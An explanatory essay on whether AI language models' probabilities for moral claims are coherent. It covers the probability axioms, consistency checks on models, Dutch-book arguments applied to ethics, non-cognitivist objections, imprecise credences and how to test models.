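# Probabilistic coherence of AI credences about moral claims

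## What it means to give a moral claim a probability

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about right and wrong, and will give a probability that a moral claim is true if a user asks. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" and, in a separate conversation, 0.4 to the claim "it is not the case that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong". A thoughtful person might hold either probability on its own, but the two are inconsistent. The second claim is true exactly when the first is false, so a model that gives 0.7 to the first should give 0.3 to the second.

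A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A moral claim is a statement that something is right, wrong, permissible, good or bad. A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. For example, a credence of 0.7 that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and a credence of 0.4 that it is not wrong are incoherent, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. A researcher can establish this without knowing whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

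### What the number measures

Uncertainty about morality differs from uncertainty about the facts of a case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could either eat out or donate it to buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she is morally uncertain whether she is obliged to donate it, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If she also doubted whether the nets would reach anyone, she would have both moral and factual uncertainty.

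Most practical questions involve both factual and moral uncertainty. A person may be unsure how much a pig in a crowded shed suffers, and also unsure how much a pig's suffering counts. A credence of 0.7 could come from either doubt. To measure only the moral uncertainty, a tester has to specify the facts in the question. The rules of probability apply to both kinds of uncertainty, so a coherence check still works when they are mixed, as long as the facts stay the same from one question to the next.

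A credence that an act is wrong also differs from an estimate of how many people think it is wrong. A model could be 0.9 confident that an act is wrong and estimate that a fifth of adults agree. A survey could settle the estimate but has no direct bearing on the credence. Confusing the two can make correct answers look incoherent. Suppose half of a population calls an act wrong, 35% deny that it is wrong and 15% have no view. A model that took the question to be about opinion would answer 0.5 for "wrong" and 0.35 for "not wrong", which sum to 0.85 instead of 1 even though both match the poll.

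Some philosophers doubt that a basic moral claim can have a probability between 0 and 1. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, traces this doubt to particular interpretations of probability. If probability is frequency, a basic moral claim can't have an intermediate probability, because it isn't true on some occasions and false on others. If probability is objective chance, a claim that is necessarily true has a probability of 1. The easiest reply is that these probabilities are credences, and people do have intermediate degrees of confidence in moral claims. For example, someone may suspect, without being sure, that only an act's consequences affect whether it is right.

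Sepielli thinks this reply leaves something out, because action should be guided, and blame affected, by how well-grounded a person's confidence is. He prefers to speak of epistemic probabilities, which people voice when they express a credence instead of reporting on their own minds. "I am 70% confident that this is wrong" is about the speaker, whereas "There is a 70% probability that this is wrong" is about the act. A consideration can raise such a probability without settling the matter. One of his examples is the claim that you ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. The doctrine of double effect, on which intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm, is one reason to think the push wrong. If the doctrine is false, the claim becomes more probable but not certain, since there may be another objection to pushing.

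A coherence test applies to the numbers a model gives, whether or not the model has confidence in the sense that a person does. The test also does not require anyone's confidence to be exact to two decimal places. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as numbers from 0 to 1 but do not assume that people's credences are that precise, so a tester has reason to ignore very small inconsistencies.

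### The axioms and the rules a test uses

Probability theory rests on three axioms. Write P(A) for the probability of a claim A.

1. P(A) is never less than 0.
2. If A is a logical truth, such as "either lying is wrong or it is not the case that lying is wrong", then P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Everything required for a test follows from these and one definition. As a running example, let A be "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", with credence 0.7, and B be "buying eggs from caged hens is wrong", with credence 0.6.

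The complement of a claim A is not-A, the claim that is true exactly when A is false. A and not-A cannot both be true, so by the third axiom P(A or not-A) = P(A) + P(not-A). "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so by the second axiom its probability is 1. Therefore P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, which is the rule that the model's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 broke. It also follows that no probability exceeds 1.

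A claim is never more probable than anything it entails. If C entails A, then A is true whenever C is true, and A may also be true when C is false, so P(A) = P(C) + P(A and not-C). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at least P(C). For example, "eating any meat is wrong" entails "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", so a model that gives the second claim a probability of 0.7 can coherently give the first at most 0.7.

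The probability of a conjunction has an upper and a lower limit. "A and B" entails both A and B, so it can be no more probable than the less probable of the two. The lower limit comes from splitting "A or B" into A and "B without A". The probability of "B without A" is P(B) – P(A and B), so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) – P(A and B). Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) – 1. A model that gives the two claims probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 must therefore give the claim that both practices are wrong a probability from 0.3 to 0.6.

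The conditional probability P(A given B) is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is above 0, so P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). If the model's credence is 0.7 that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong (A), 0.6 that buying the eggs is wrong (B), and 0.9 in A given B, then its credence in both must be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. P(A and B) also equals P(B given A) × P(A), so its credence in B given A must be 0.54 / 0.7, or about 0.77. The equality of the two products is a form of Bayes' rule.

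A model's answers can pass these checks in pairs and still be incoherent as a set. Suppose an act must be exactly one of obligatory, optional or wrong, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. Any two of these probabilities sum to 1, which is allowed, but all three sum to 1.5 when they must sum to 1.

### Why coherence, when nobody has the answers

The usual way to judge a set of probabilities is to check how often the claims turn out to be true. Psychologists have done this for people's answers to factual questions. According to figures that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues note that this method cannot directly reveal overconfidence about fundamental moral claims, which they attribute to such claims being necessarily true. The lack of answers that all sides accept seems the more important obstacle,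 because truths of arithmetic are also necessary and we can still count how many sums a person gets right. As an indirect measure, MacAskill and colleagues suggest counting how often people change their minds, since someone who is 99% confident in a moral theory and abandons it a year later was probably overconfident.

Coherence can be checked directly. Betting on incoherent credences exposes a person to a guaranteed loss, but a simpler reason to look for them is that they cannot all be right. Whatever credence the arguments support in a claim about factory farming, they support 1 minus that number in its negation. If a model gives 0.7 to the claim and 0.4 to its negation, at least one of those answers is wrong.

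Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a method for testing AI models whose judgments people cannot grade. The method builds on metamorphic testing, in which programmers run a program several times and check that its outputs are related as they should be. In the paper's example, a model forecasts a 50% chance that Argentina will win the 2026 football World Cup. Whether or not that forecast is good, the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check alone cannot show which.

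They tried the method in three domains. The first was chess, where the best programs far outplay the people who might correct them. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win. Leela Chess Zero, one of these programs, scores positions from –1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

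In the second domain, forecasting, Fluri and colleagues used the probability rules themselves to check consistency. They put 175 pairs of questions, each a question and its negation, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI models of that time. They called a violation strong if the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by more than 0.2. (The factory-farming answers above miss by 0.1 and would not count.) GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 52.6% of pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. On Bayes' rule, GPT-4 did little better than the older model, with 58.8% against 68.6%. GPT-4's rates on the two rules don't show how much harder Bayes' rule is, because the researchers measured violations of it by the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted as strong. When they asked an identical question four times, they found that random variation between runs accounted for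 less than 20% of the strong violations they had found between paraphrases.

The third domain, law, was the closest to ethics, since people often disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, along with altered versions in which the record was plainly better or worse, and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one. This check relies on the value judgment that a worse record should never help a suspect. Few people would object to that, but for many moral questions a tester would struggle to find a premise that everyone shares. The probability axioms require no moral premise, so people who disagree about eating meat can still agree that it is incoherent to give a claim about it a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.4.

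Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even though nobody knows it, and applying their method to moral claims requires the same assumption. Philosophers who hold that moral judgments are not beliefs, and so are not true or false in the ordinary way, would not accept this assumption for ethics. A test also depends on the two claims being complements, and claims in ordinary moral wording can easily fail to be.

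### Coherent and terrible

Passing such a test is weak evidence of good judgment. Fluri and colleagues warn that failing to find inconsistencies does not show that a model is correct, and in ethics a consistent model can be as wrong as it is possible to be. A model could give 0.02 to "slavery is wrong", 0.98 to its complement, 0.03 to "torturing prisoners for fun is wrong", 0.97 to its complement, and 0.01 to the claim that both are wrong. These credences satisfy every rule above. Swapping each claim with its complement throughout produces a decent person's credences: 0.98 that slavery is wrong, 0.97 that such torture is wrong, and 0.96 that both are. Both sets satisfy the axioms equally well. The model's confidence doesn't justify the first set either. Sepielli remarks that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi's heinous acts because he was very confident in the moral view behind them.

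Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A common way to score it is to take the difference between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), square it, and add up the squares, so lower scores are better. Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. A model that gives this claim 0.7 and its negation 0.4 is incoherent, and it scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A model that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 is coherent, but it scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. So an incoherent model can be much more accurate than a coherent one.

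Coherence and accuracy are still linked. Moving the incoherent answers to 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1, improves the score either way, from 0.25 to 0.245 if the practice is wrong and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it isn't. The improvement is very small, however, and most of the error in a model's moral credences could remain.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the character and values it wants them to have. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions with "the same interest, rigor, and humility" as empirical claims about the world, and to recognize that "it's possible to try to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethical positions are views about what morality is, such as whether there are moral truths at all.) It also wants Claude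 to treat moral intuitions as "data points even when they resist systematic justification".

Anthropic asks Claude to recognize that trying to be calibrated is possible, which is softer than instructing it to be calibrated. Anthropic is firmer in the document's discussion of honesty, where it asks Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". That standard applies to claims of every kind.

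OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI now asks models to be transparent about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This rule about knowledge is too general to read as a statement about moral uncertainty.

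A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are true. Nobody can count how many moral claims are true, but an outsider can still show that a developer has fallen short of calibration if the model's probabilities are incoherent. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to each of a hundred moral claims and 0.4 to each of their complements. If it were calibrated, 70 of the claims and 40 of the complements would be true, for a total of 110. But exactly one member of each pair is true, so the total must be 100. This shows that the model is miscalibrated without settling any moral question. If the model had instead assigned 0.3 to each complement, the totals would have matched, and checking its calibration would have required working out how many of the hundred moral claims were true.

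## The Dutch-book argument applied to moral claims

In the best-known argument for coherence, credences set the prices of bets. If a person's credence in a claim is 0.7, then 70p is, in her view, a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose Ruth has the two credences from the earlier example: 0.7 that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and 0.4 that it is not. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each claim at the price she thinks fair, for a total of £1.10. Exactly one of the claims is true, so only one ticket pays £1, and Ruth loses 10p whichever it is.

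| | If it is wrong | If it is not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "wrong", price 70p | +30p | –70p |
| Ticket on "not wrong", price 40p | –40p | +60p |
| Total | –10p | –10p |

Ruth loses 10p whatever the truth about meat, and the bookmaker needs no knowledge of ethics to win it. If her credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.5 and 0.3, he would have bought both tickets from her for 80p and collected £1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee her a loss. The loss grows with the gap between her total and 1, so it can also measure how incoherent her credences are.

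The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", which mentions it only in passing. Bruno de Finetti later called credences "coherent" if no bookmaker could exploit them in this way.

### The theorem and its converse

Ruth's book is one case of a general result. A person who bets on a claim with stake S and betting quotient q pays qS for a ticket worth S if the claim is true. She gains S – qS if it is true and loses qS if it is false. According to the Dutch book theorem, if a set of betting quotients breaks the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side.

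The proof shows, for each axiom, how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose credences violate it. A negative credence is the easiest to exploit. If Ruth's credence in a claim is –0.1, she will pay the bookmaker 10p to take a £1 ticket on it, and she owes him another £1 if the claim is true. If her credence in the logical truth "either lying is wrong or it is not the case that lying is wrong" is only 0.95, the bookmaker buys a £1 ticket on it from her for 95p and she has to pay him £1, so she loses 5p.

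For the third axiom, suppose that an act must be obligatory, optional or wrong, and that it is permissible if it is either of the first two. Ruth gives 0.3 to "obligatory", 0.3 to "optional" and 0.7 to "permissible", although the last figure should be 0.6. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on "permissible" for 70p and buys tickets on "obligatory" and "optional" from her for 30p each, which leaves her 10p down. She loses that 10p in every case, because if the act is permissible she collects £1 on her ticket and pays the bookmaker £1 on one of his, and if it is wrong no ticket pays.

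To bet on a conditional credence, Ruth needs a ticket that the bookmaker refunds if the condition is false. Suppose her credences are 0.6 in B, 0.9 in A given B, and 0.4 in "A and B", although coherence with the first two requires 0.54 for the third. The bookmaker sells her a £1 conditional ticket on A given B for 90p, and a second ticket, for 54p, that pays 90p if B is true. He also buys from her, for 40p, a £1 ticket on "A and B". If B is false, he refunds the 90p, and she loses 54p – 40p = 14p. She loses the same amount in the other two cases, and this loss in pounds equals the gap between 0.54 and 0.40.

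The argument favors coherence only if coherent people are not exposed to Dutch books too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if betting quotients obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. When Ruth's credences are coherent, each bet at her fair price has an average gain of zero, weighting every outcome by her credence in it. Any package of such bets therefore also has an average gain of zero, which would be impossible if it lost money in every case.

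### From prices to irrationality

The step from these theorems to a rule about belief needs several premises. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, a doctoral thesis, asks whether those premises hold up as well for moral claims as for factual ones. In outline, his version of the argument runs:

1. Your credences match the prices at which you would trade bets.
2. Someone can make a Dutch book against you if and only if those prices break the probability axioms.
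3. If someone can make a Dutch book against you, you are open to a sure loss.
4. If you are open to a sure loss, you are irrational.

It follows that incoherent credences are irrational. The second premise is mathematics, and philosophers have disputed the other three for every kind of claim. Vallinder sets those general disputes aside. He takes the position of someone who already accepts the probability axioms for factual credences and looks for reasons to treat moral ones differently.

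Brian Hedden has objected to the Dutch-book argument that people should decide by expected utility, weighting each outcome of a bet by their credence in it, even when their credences are incoherent. By this method, the ticket on "wrong" is worth 0.7 × 30p – 0.4 × 70p = –7p to Ruth, and the ticket on "not wrong" is worth 0.4 × 60p – 0.7 × 40p = –4p, so she should refuse both. Her fair prices are then about 64p and 36p, which add up to £1, so the bookmaker can't profit by selling her both tickets.

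Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example in which Hedden's method goes badly wrong. Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will not rain tomorrow, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and Esther has 0.99. Neither sees any chance of losing a bet on rain, so expected utility requires both to pay anything up to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. But surely Dima may refuse a price that Esther accepts. Pettigrew suggests that an incoherent person may follow either method, so Ruth is allowed but not obliged to pay £1.10 for her tickets. The argument then needs a stronger final premise, that credences are irrational if they even permit a guaranteed loss. He expects anyone who accepted the original premise to accept this one too.

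### Who could settle a moral bet

Bets on moral claims, such as whether eating meat is wrong, are hard to settle because no event ever shows who won. Vallinder replies that many factual bets have the same problem. For example, nobody could settle a bet on how fast the universe will be expanding at some date after all intelligent life has died out.

A critic could answer that we at least know what would make the claim about the universe true. So Vallinder asks us to imagine that God will tell the bettor whether the moral claim is true. This works even if God doesn't exist, as long as the bettor believes that God, or some similarly reliable being, will tell her, because her fair price depends only on what she expects.

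The reply works if Ruth is certain that the informant will have an answer. If she thought the informant might say that the question has no answer, she couldn't count on her two tickets to pay £1 between them. So the bet, like the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues, presupposes that a true answer exists.

### What money is worth

The first premise assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to the bettor however much money she has and whatever turns out to be true. That is unrealistic even for ordinary bets. As Vallinder points out, if you are £2 short of a train ticket, £1 is worth much less than half as much to you as £2.

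Bets on moral claims raise a further problem, because how much good a sum of money does may depend on which moral theory is true. Suppose that Ruth would give her winnings to charity, that her credence in utilitarianism is 0.5, and that each pound matters twice as much if utilitarianism is true as it does otherwise. Her expected gain and loss then balance at a price of 67p for a bet that pays £1 if utilitarianism is true, and 33p for a bet that pays £1 if it is false. No bookmaker can exploit those prices, but they no longer match her credences, so testing her prices doesn't show whether her credences are coherent.

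The usual repair is to state the bets in units of utility instead of money. Utility is normally defined through a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she had both a utility function and coherent credences. But that theorem is already an argument for coherence, so the Dutch book would add nothing. Vallinder thinks the repair is even worse in ethics. To cover moral uncertainty in general, the theorem has to assume that we can compare amounts of value between any two moral theories, and some pairs may not be comparable.

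Vallinder turns instead to David Christensen, who does not think the argument is about money. Christensen (1996) observes that no clever bookmaker knows our credences and can compel us to bet, so vulnerability to Dutch books is not a practical liability. In the version Vallinder uses, Christensen considers "simple agents", who value money linearly and care about nothing else. A simple agent's credences sanction certain bets as fair, whether or not she would actually place them. A set of bets that is logically certain to lose her money is defective by her own standards, and if her credences sanction every bet in such a set, they are defective too. Christensen then argues that the defect does not depend on her odd preferences, so anyone with the same credences has it, including people who care about much more than money.

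This removes the moral problem, because a simple agent is indifferent to what the true moral theory implies about the value of money. If Ruth were a simple agent with credence 0.7 in a claim, her fair price for a ticket on it would be 70p, even if the claim were about utilitarianism.

Vallinder considers what follows if it is irrational to bet in a way that ignores your own moral convictions. An agent who is certain of one theory can simply follow it. But an agent who divides her credence equally between two theories, only one of which values money linearly, will sometimes find that one favors a bet and the other opposes it. If she may do as she likes, her choices don't reveal her credences. If she is supposed to weigh the theories against each other, she again has to compare value between them. Vallinder therefore defends the simple agent, arguing that a person can have moral beliefs, and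 be unsure of them, while thinking that self-interest always outweighs morality in deciding what to do. He concedes that readers who call this irrational will find the argument less compelling. Philosophers who think that a sincere moral judgment must motivate a person at least a little will doubt that a simple agent can have moral beliefs. Others object to this style of argument in general, including Maher, who criticizes Christensen's version and others in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*.

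### Whether bets add up

The third premise relies on the package principle, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets. The principle can fail when each extra pound is not worth the same to the bettor. For example, someone £2 short of a train ticket may care little about one £1 prize but a great deal about two. It can also fail when placing one bet gives the bettor evidence about another. Vallinder sees no extra difficulty for the principle in ethics. Simple agents value each extra pound equally, and he stipulates that they do not treat their own betting as evidence.

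A critic might also object that Ruth would never pay £1.10 for two tickets that obviously pay £1 between them. She probably wouldn't if she saw them together, but she would then be valuing the same pair at £1 when she considers the tickets together and at £1.10 when she considers them one at a time. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and valuing the same thing in two ways is a natural way to understand what they meant. A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation cannot compare its answers to detect this inconsistency.

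### When a loss is sure

A bettor can be bound to lose without having made a mistake in reasoning. Vallinder gives the example of someone in the early 19th century who bets that water is not H2O. Water is H2O in every possible world, so this person is bound to lose, but because of ignorance of chemistry rather than irrationality.

Moral theories raise the same problem. Many philosophers think that if utilitarianism is true, it is true in every possible world. Suppose it is true. Then anyone who spends 50p on a ticket that pays £1 if utilitarianism is false will lose 50p in every possible world. If this guaranteed loss were enough to make a person irrational, the argument would require all of us to give the true moral theory a credence of 1, even though we don't know which theory that is.

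*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) defines sure loss in a way that avoids this result. An agent is incoherent if and only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. An interpretation can change the meaning of any word except logical ones such as "not", "and" and "all". In Vallinder's illustration, "All triangles are asparaguses" is true if "triangle" means hippopotamus and "asparagus" means mammal. Similarly, the statement of utilitarianism is false under some interpretation, and under that interpretation the 50p ticket wins. Ruth, however, loses money under every interpretation. Whatever "eating factory-farmed meat" and "wrong" mean, a claim and its negation cannot both be true, so she gets back only £1 for her £1.10.

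Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, argues that this account fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence. Someone who gives 0.7 to "this act is wrong" and 0.7 to "this act is permissible" is surely at least as confused as Ruth. Yet the account seems not to count these credences as incoherent, because the conflict depends on the meanings of "wrong" and "permissible". If "permissible" meant "common", both claims could be true. A tester who relies on Mahtani's account should therefore write the second claim as an explicit negation of the first.

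Vallinder can handle such pairs because he represents a moral claim as the set of moral theories on which it is true. Philosophers commonly represent a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If moral truths are necessary, every true moral claim is then the same set, containing all the worlds, and every false one is the empty set, so nobody could have credence 0.7 in one moral truth and 0.6 in another. On Vallinder's representation, "lying is always wrong" is the set of theories that imply it, and "utilitarianism is correct", if it refers to one fully specified theory, is a set with one member. He borrows a framework for the theories from Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who describe a theory by the properties of an option that matter in each situation and a ranking of sets of such properties. In a simple hedonistic utilitarianism, only amounts of pleasure matter and more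 is better.

If a person divides her credence among moral theories, her credence in a moral claim is her total credence in the theories on which it is true. Suppose she has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in a theory of animal rights and 0.3 in a contract theory on which we owe nothing to creatures that cannot make agreements. If eating factory-farmed meat is wrong on the first two theories but not on the third, her credence that it is wrong is 0.7, and her credence that it is not wrong is 0.3. When a question involves both moral and factual uncertainty, Vallinder uses pairs of a possible world and a moral theory.

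If a sure loss means a loss on every moral theory, doubting utilitarianism does not lead to one, because a bet against utilitarianism wins if another theory is correct. The confused person above, however, pays £1.40 for tickets on "wrong" and "permissible" and gets back at most £1, because no theory makes the same act both. This definition requires deciding which theories to include in the set. For example, a bet that every choice has at least one permissible option cannot lose only if the set excludes theories that allow tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong.

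Mahtani later became much more skeptical. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* lists several things that a "guaranteed" loss could mean, including a loss in every possible world, in every world where the agent has her actual credences, or under every interpretation of the words. Each meaning makes a different group of people open to Dutch books. Nearly everybody is irrational if a loss on any one conceivable reading is enough, and nobody is if the loss must occur on all of them. Choosing a reading because it picks out the people who really are irrational would beg the question against someone who doubts that incoherence is irrational. Mahtani concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality.

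Her objection is serious for anyone who hopes to prove, from premises that a doubter must accept, that incoherence is irrational. It matters less for the practical use of the negation check. Ruth loses money on all three of the readings just mentioned, so we can fault her without choosing among them. She would escape this criticism only on a reading that allowed a claim and its negation to be true together.

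### Hájek's mirror image

If 70p and 40p are fair prices by Ruth's credences, she should be as willing to sell tickets at those prices as to buy them. A careless bookmaker might buy both tickets from her for £1.10, and she would pay him £1 and keep 10p. Alan Hájek used this symmetry to show that for any credences that break the axioms, there is a set of bets, each fair by those credences, that guarantees a gain. He calls such a set a Czech book. The prospect of a sure gain therefore seems as good a reason to break the axioms as the prospect of a sure loss is to obey them.

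According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek himself shows how to repair the argument. The original version considers only bets that are exactly fair, but a sensible person also accepts bets that are better than fair. Suppose that Ruth's sister has coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3. She would sell the first ticket for 70p, which she considers fair, and would gladly sell the second for 40p, since she values it at only 30p. She makes the same 10p as Ruth. But she would refuse to buy the second ticket for 40p, so the bookmaker cannot make her lose money as Ruth does. Incoherent people are therefore the only ones who can be made to take a sure loss, although anyone can make a sure gain.

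The repair restores the asymmetry, but the losses remain hypothetical because Ruth can decline to bet or may never meet a bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which incoherence seems more reasonable than coherence. A person who has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth may sensibly give it a credence of 0.5, although the axioms require 1 if it is. Much moral thinking is working out whether principles conflict, so a tester should not expect anyone to see every logical connection at once, though the connection between a claim and its explicit negation is about as easy to see as any.

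Vallinder also examines an argument from accuracy, for those who find betting too remote from belief. It generalizes the earlier observation that moving Ruth's answers to 0.65 and 0.35 improves her score either way. The argument uses measures of accuracy that meet a standard condition: a coherent person must always expect her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. On any such measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is, and no coherent set has such an alternative. Vallinder finds no special problem with this argument in ethics, provided that "whatever the truth is" covers more than the metaphysically possible worlds. Mahtani's objection applies here too, because someone has to decide which possibilities count.

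### If moral judgments are not beliefs

Everything so far assumes cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false, and Vallinder states that his conclusions are conditional on it. Non-cognitivists think that a person who calls stealing wrong is expressing something closer to a desire, such as disapproval. On the simplest version of this view, no fact could settle Ruth's bets, and it is not obvious what would be mistaken about having two attitudes with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4.

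To apply probabilistic coherence to moral judgments, non-cognitivists have to find an attitude that comes in degrees and explain why the degrees should obey the probability axioms. Strength of disapproval is the obvious candidate, but it already seems to represent how wrong we think something is. The philosopher Michael Smith noticed that moral judgments vary both in how sure we are and in how much we think is at stake. A person can be certain that white lies are slightly wrong and only half convinced that eating meat is gravely wrong. The strength of her disapproval can represent her certainty or the gravity of the wrong, but not both. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some forms of non-cognitivism can represent both, including any form with a chance of explaining the logical relations between moral sentences.

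Those logical relations are themselves a problem, which directly affects the negation check. In the simplest theory, "Ruth thinks that stealing is wrong" means that Ruth disapproves of stealing. We can add "not" in two places. "Ruth does not disapprove of stealing" is true of someone who has never considered the matter, and "Ruth disapproves of not stealing" means that she thinks stealing is a duty. Neither means that Ruth thinks stealing is not wrong. So the theory has no attitude to match "stealing is not wrong", which a tester wants to compare with "stealing is wrong".

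Mark Schroeder's solution, as Vallinder explains it, is a more general attitude of "being for" something. To think that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people for stealing, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for not blaming them. Julia Staffel builds on this kind of theory in *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019). She first finds a feature of the theory that comes in degrees, then formulates and defends rational requirements on those degrees. For Schroeder's theory, she proposes degrees of being for. Ruth would have a 0.7 degree of being for blaming people who eat factory-farmed meat, and a 0.4 degree of being for not blaming them.

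It is hard to show that this is a mistake. Someone can badly want to take a job abroad and also badly want to stay at home without being irrational, and there is no obvious reason why the strengths of those desires must add up to 1. A non-cognitivist needs to explain why being for blaming and being for not blaming are different from such desires. Vallinder leaves open what it means to be for something to a given degree, and non-cognitivists are still developing alternatives. For example, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor interprets "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty and asks what such uncertainty could be if moral language expresses desire-like attitudes.

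### Credences as ranges

A cognitivist who accepts the whole argument need not have an exact credence in every moral claim. Vallinder calls it absurd to imagine somebody with a credence of 0.345716 in utilitarianism. His case for allowing ranges starts from comparisons such as "this claim is at least as likely as that one". If a person can compare every pair of claims, and her comparisons meet certain conditions, some probability distribution fits them all. But she may have no view on whether utilitarianism is more likely to be true than the claim that pride is a vice. Vallinder thinks it can be rational to leave such pairs uncompared, as long as she could fill the gaps without contradicting herself, and he suspects that such gaps are more common in ethics than elsewhere. While gaps remain, many probability distributions may fit her comparisons, and her credence in a single claim may be a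 range.

Ranges also have to fit together. If Ruth's credence that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong runs from 0.6 to 0.8, her credence that it is not wrong must run from 0.2 to 0.4. She can protect herself from Dutch books by buying tickets only at the bottom of each range, for 60p and 20p, and selling only at the top. But if she has to give a single number for each claim, she might choose 0.7 and 0.4, which both lie within her ranges but together break the negation rule.

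Vallinder thinks credences may be ranges but don't have to be. One popular argument that they must be is that credences should never be more precise than the evidence. He shows that, on a natural reading, this principle leaves people with credences that hardly change however much evidence they get.

### New moral considerations

The argument so far concerns a person's credences at a single moment. The standard rule for changing them is conditionalization. When you learn something for certain, your new credence in a claim should equal your old credence in it given what you learned. Vallinder thinks this rule covers some moral learning. If Ruth hears that a friend whose judgment she trusts considers meat-eating wrong, her credence that it is wrong should rise by an amount that her earlier credences determine.

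The rule gives no guidance when a person meets a possibility she had never thought of. Vallinder uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's story in which you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Before reading it, you probably had no credence at all, exact or vague, in the claim that you would have to stay connected. Vallinder calls becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth". He argues that it is central to ethics because people develop moral principles by comparing them with their judgments about cases, and revise both when a new case comes up.

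Philosophers have proposed rules for awareness growth, but the plausible ones are weak. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø suggest that the ratios between your old credences should stay the same. Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele reply with a case in which you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone mentions that they might be planning your surprise party. Your credence in an affair should now fall proportionally more than your credence that your partner is overworked, so the ratio changes. Richard Bradley's rule allows this change, because it requires only that your credences stay the same on the assumption that the truth lies among the possibilities you had already considered.

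Suppose that Ruth has become coherent, with credences of 0.7 that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and 0.3 that it is not. She then hears of a moral theory, new to her, on which it is not wrong. Bradley's rule allows her to give the new theory any credence she likes. If she gives it one seventh, her credence that eating the meat is wrong falls to 0.6. If she gives it a half, it falls to 0.35. Two people could start with the same credences, hear the same theory and end up with very different credences without either breaking the rule. Suppose also that a tester asked Ruth for her credence in "wrong" before she heard of the theory, and in "not wrong" after she had given it one seventh. The tester would record 0.7 and 0.4, which sum to 1.1, although Ruth was coherent both times.

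## How to test probabilities for related moral claims

Ruth's two answers were incoherent because she heard of a new theory between the questions. A tester can avoid this problem with a language model by asking each question in a new conversation, with the same background information every time. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) questioned models about stock returns this way to mimic ordinary use, where different people ask different questions. Asking all the questions together would be a weaker test, because the model could adjust its numbers to make them coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one query, the incoherence of the model they studied most closely nearly disappeared.

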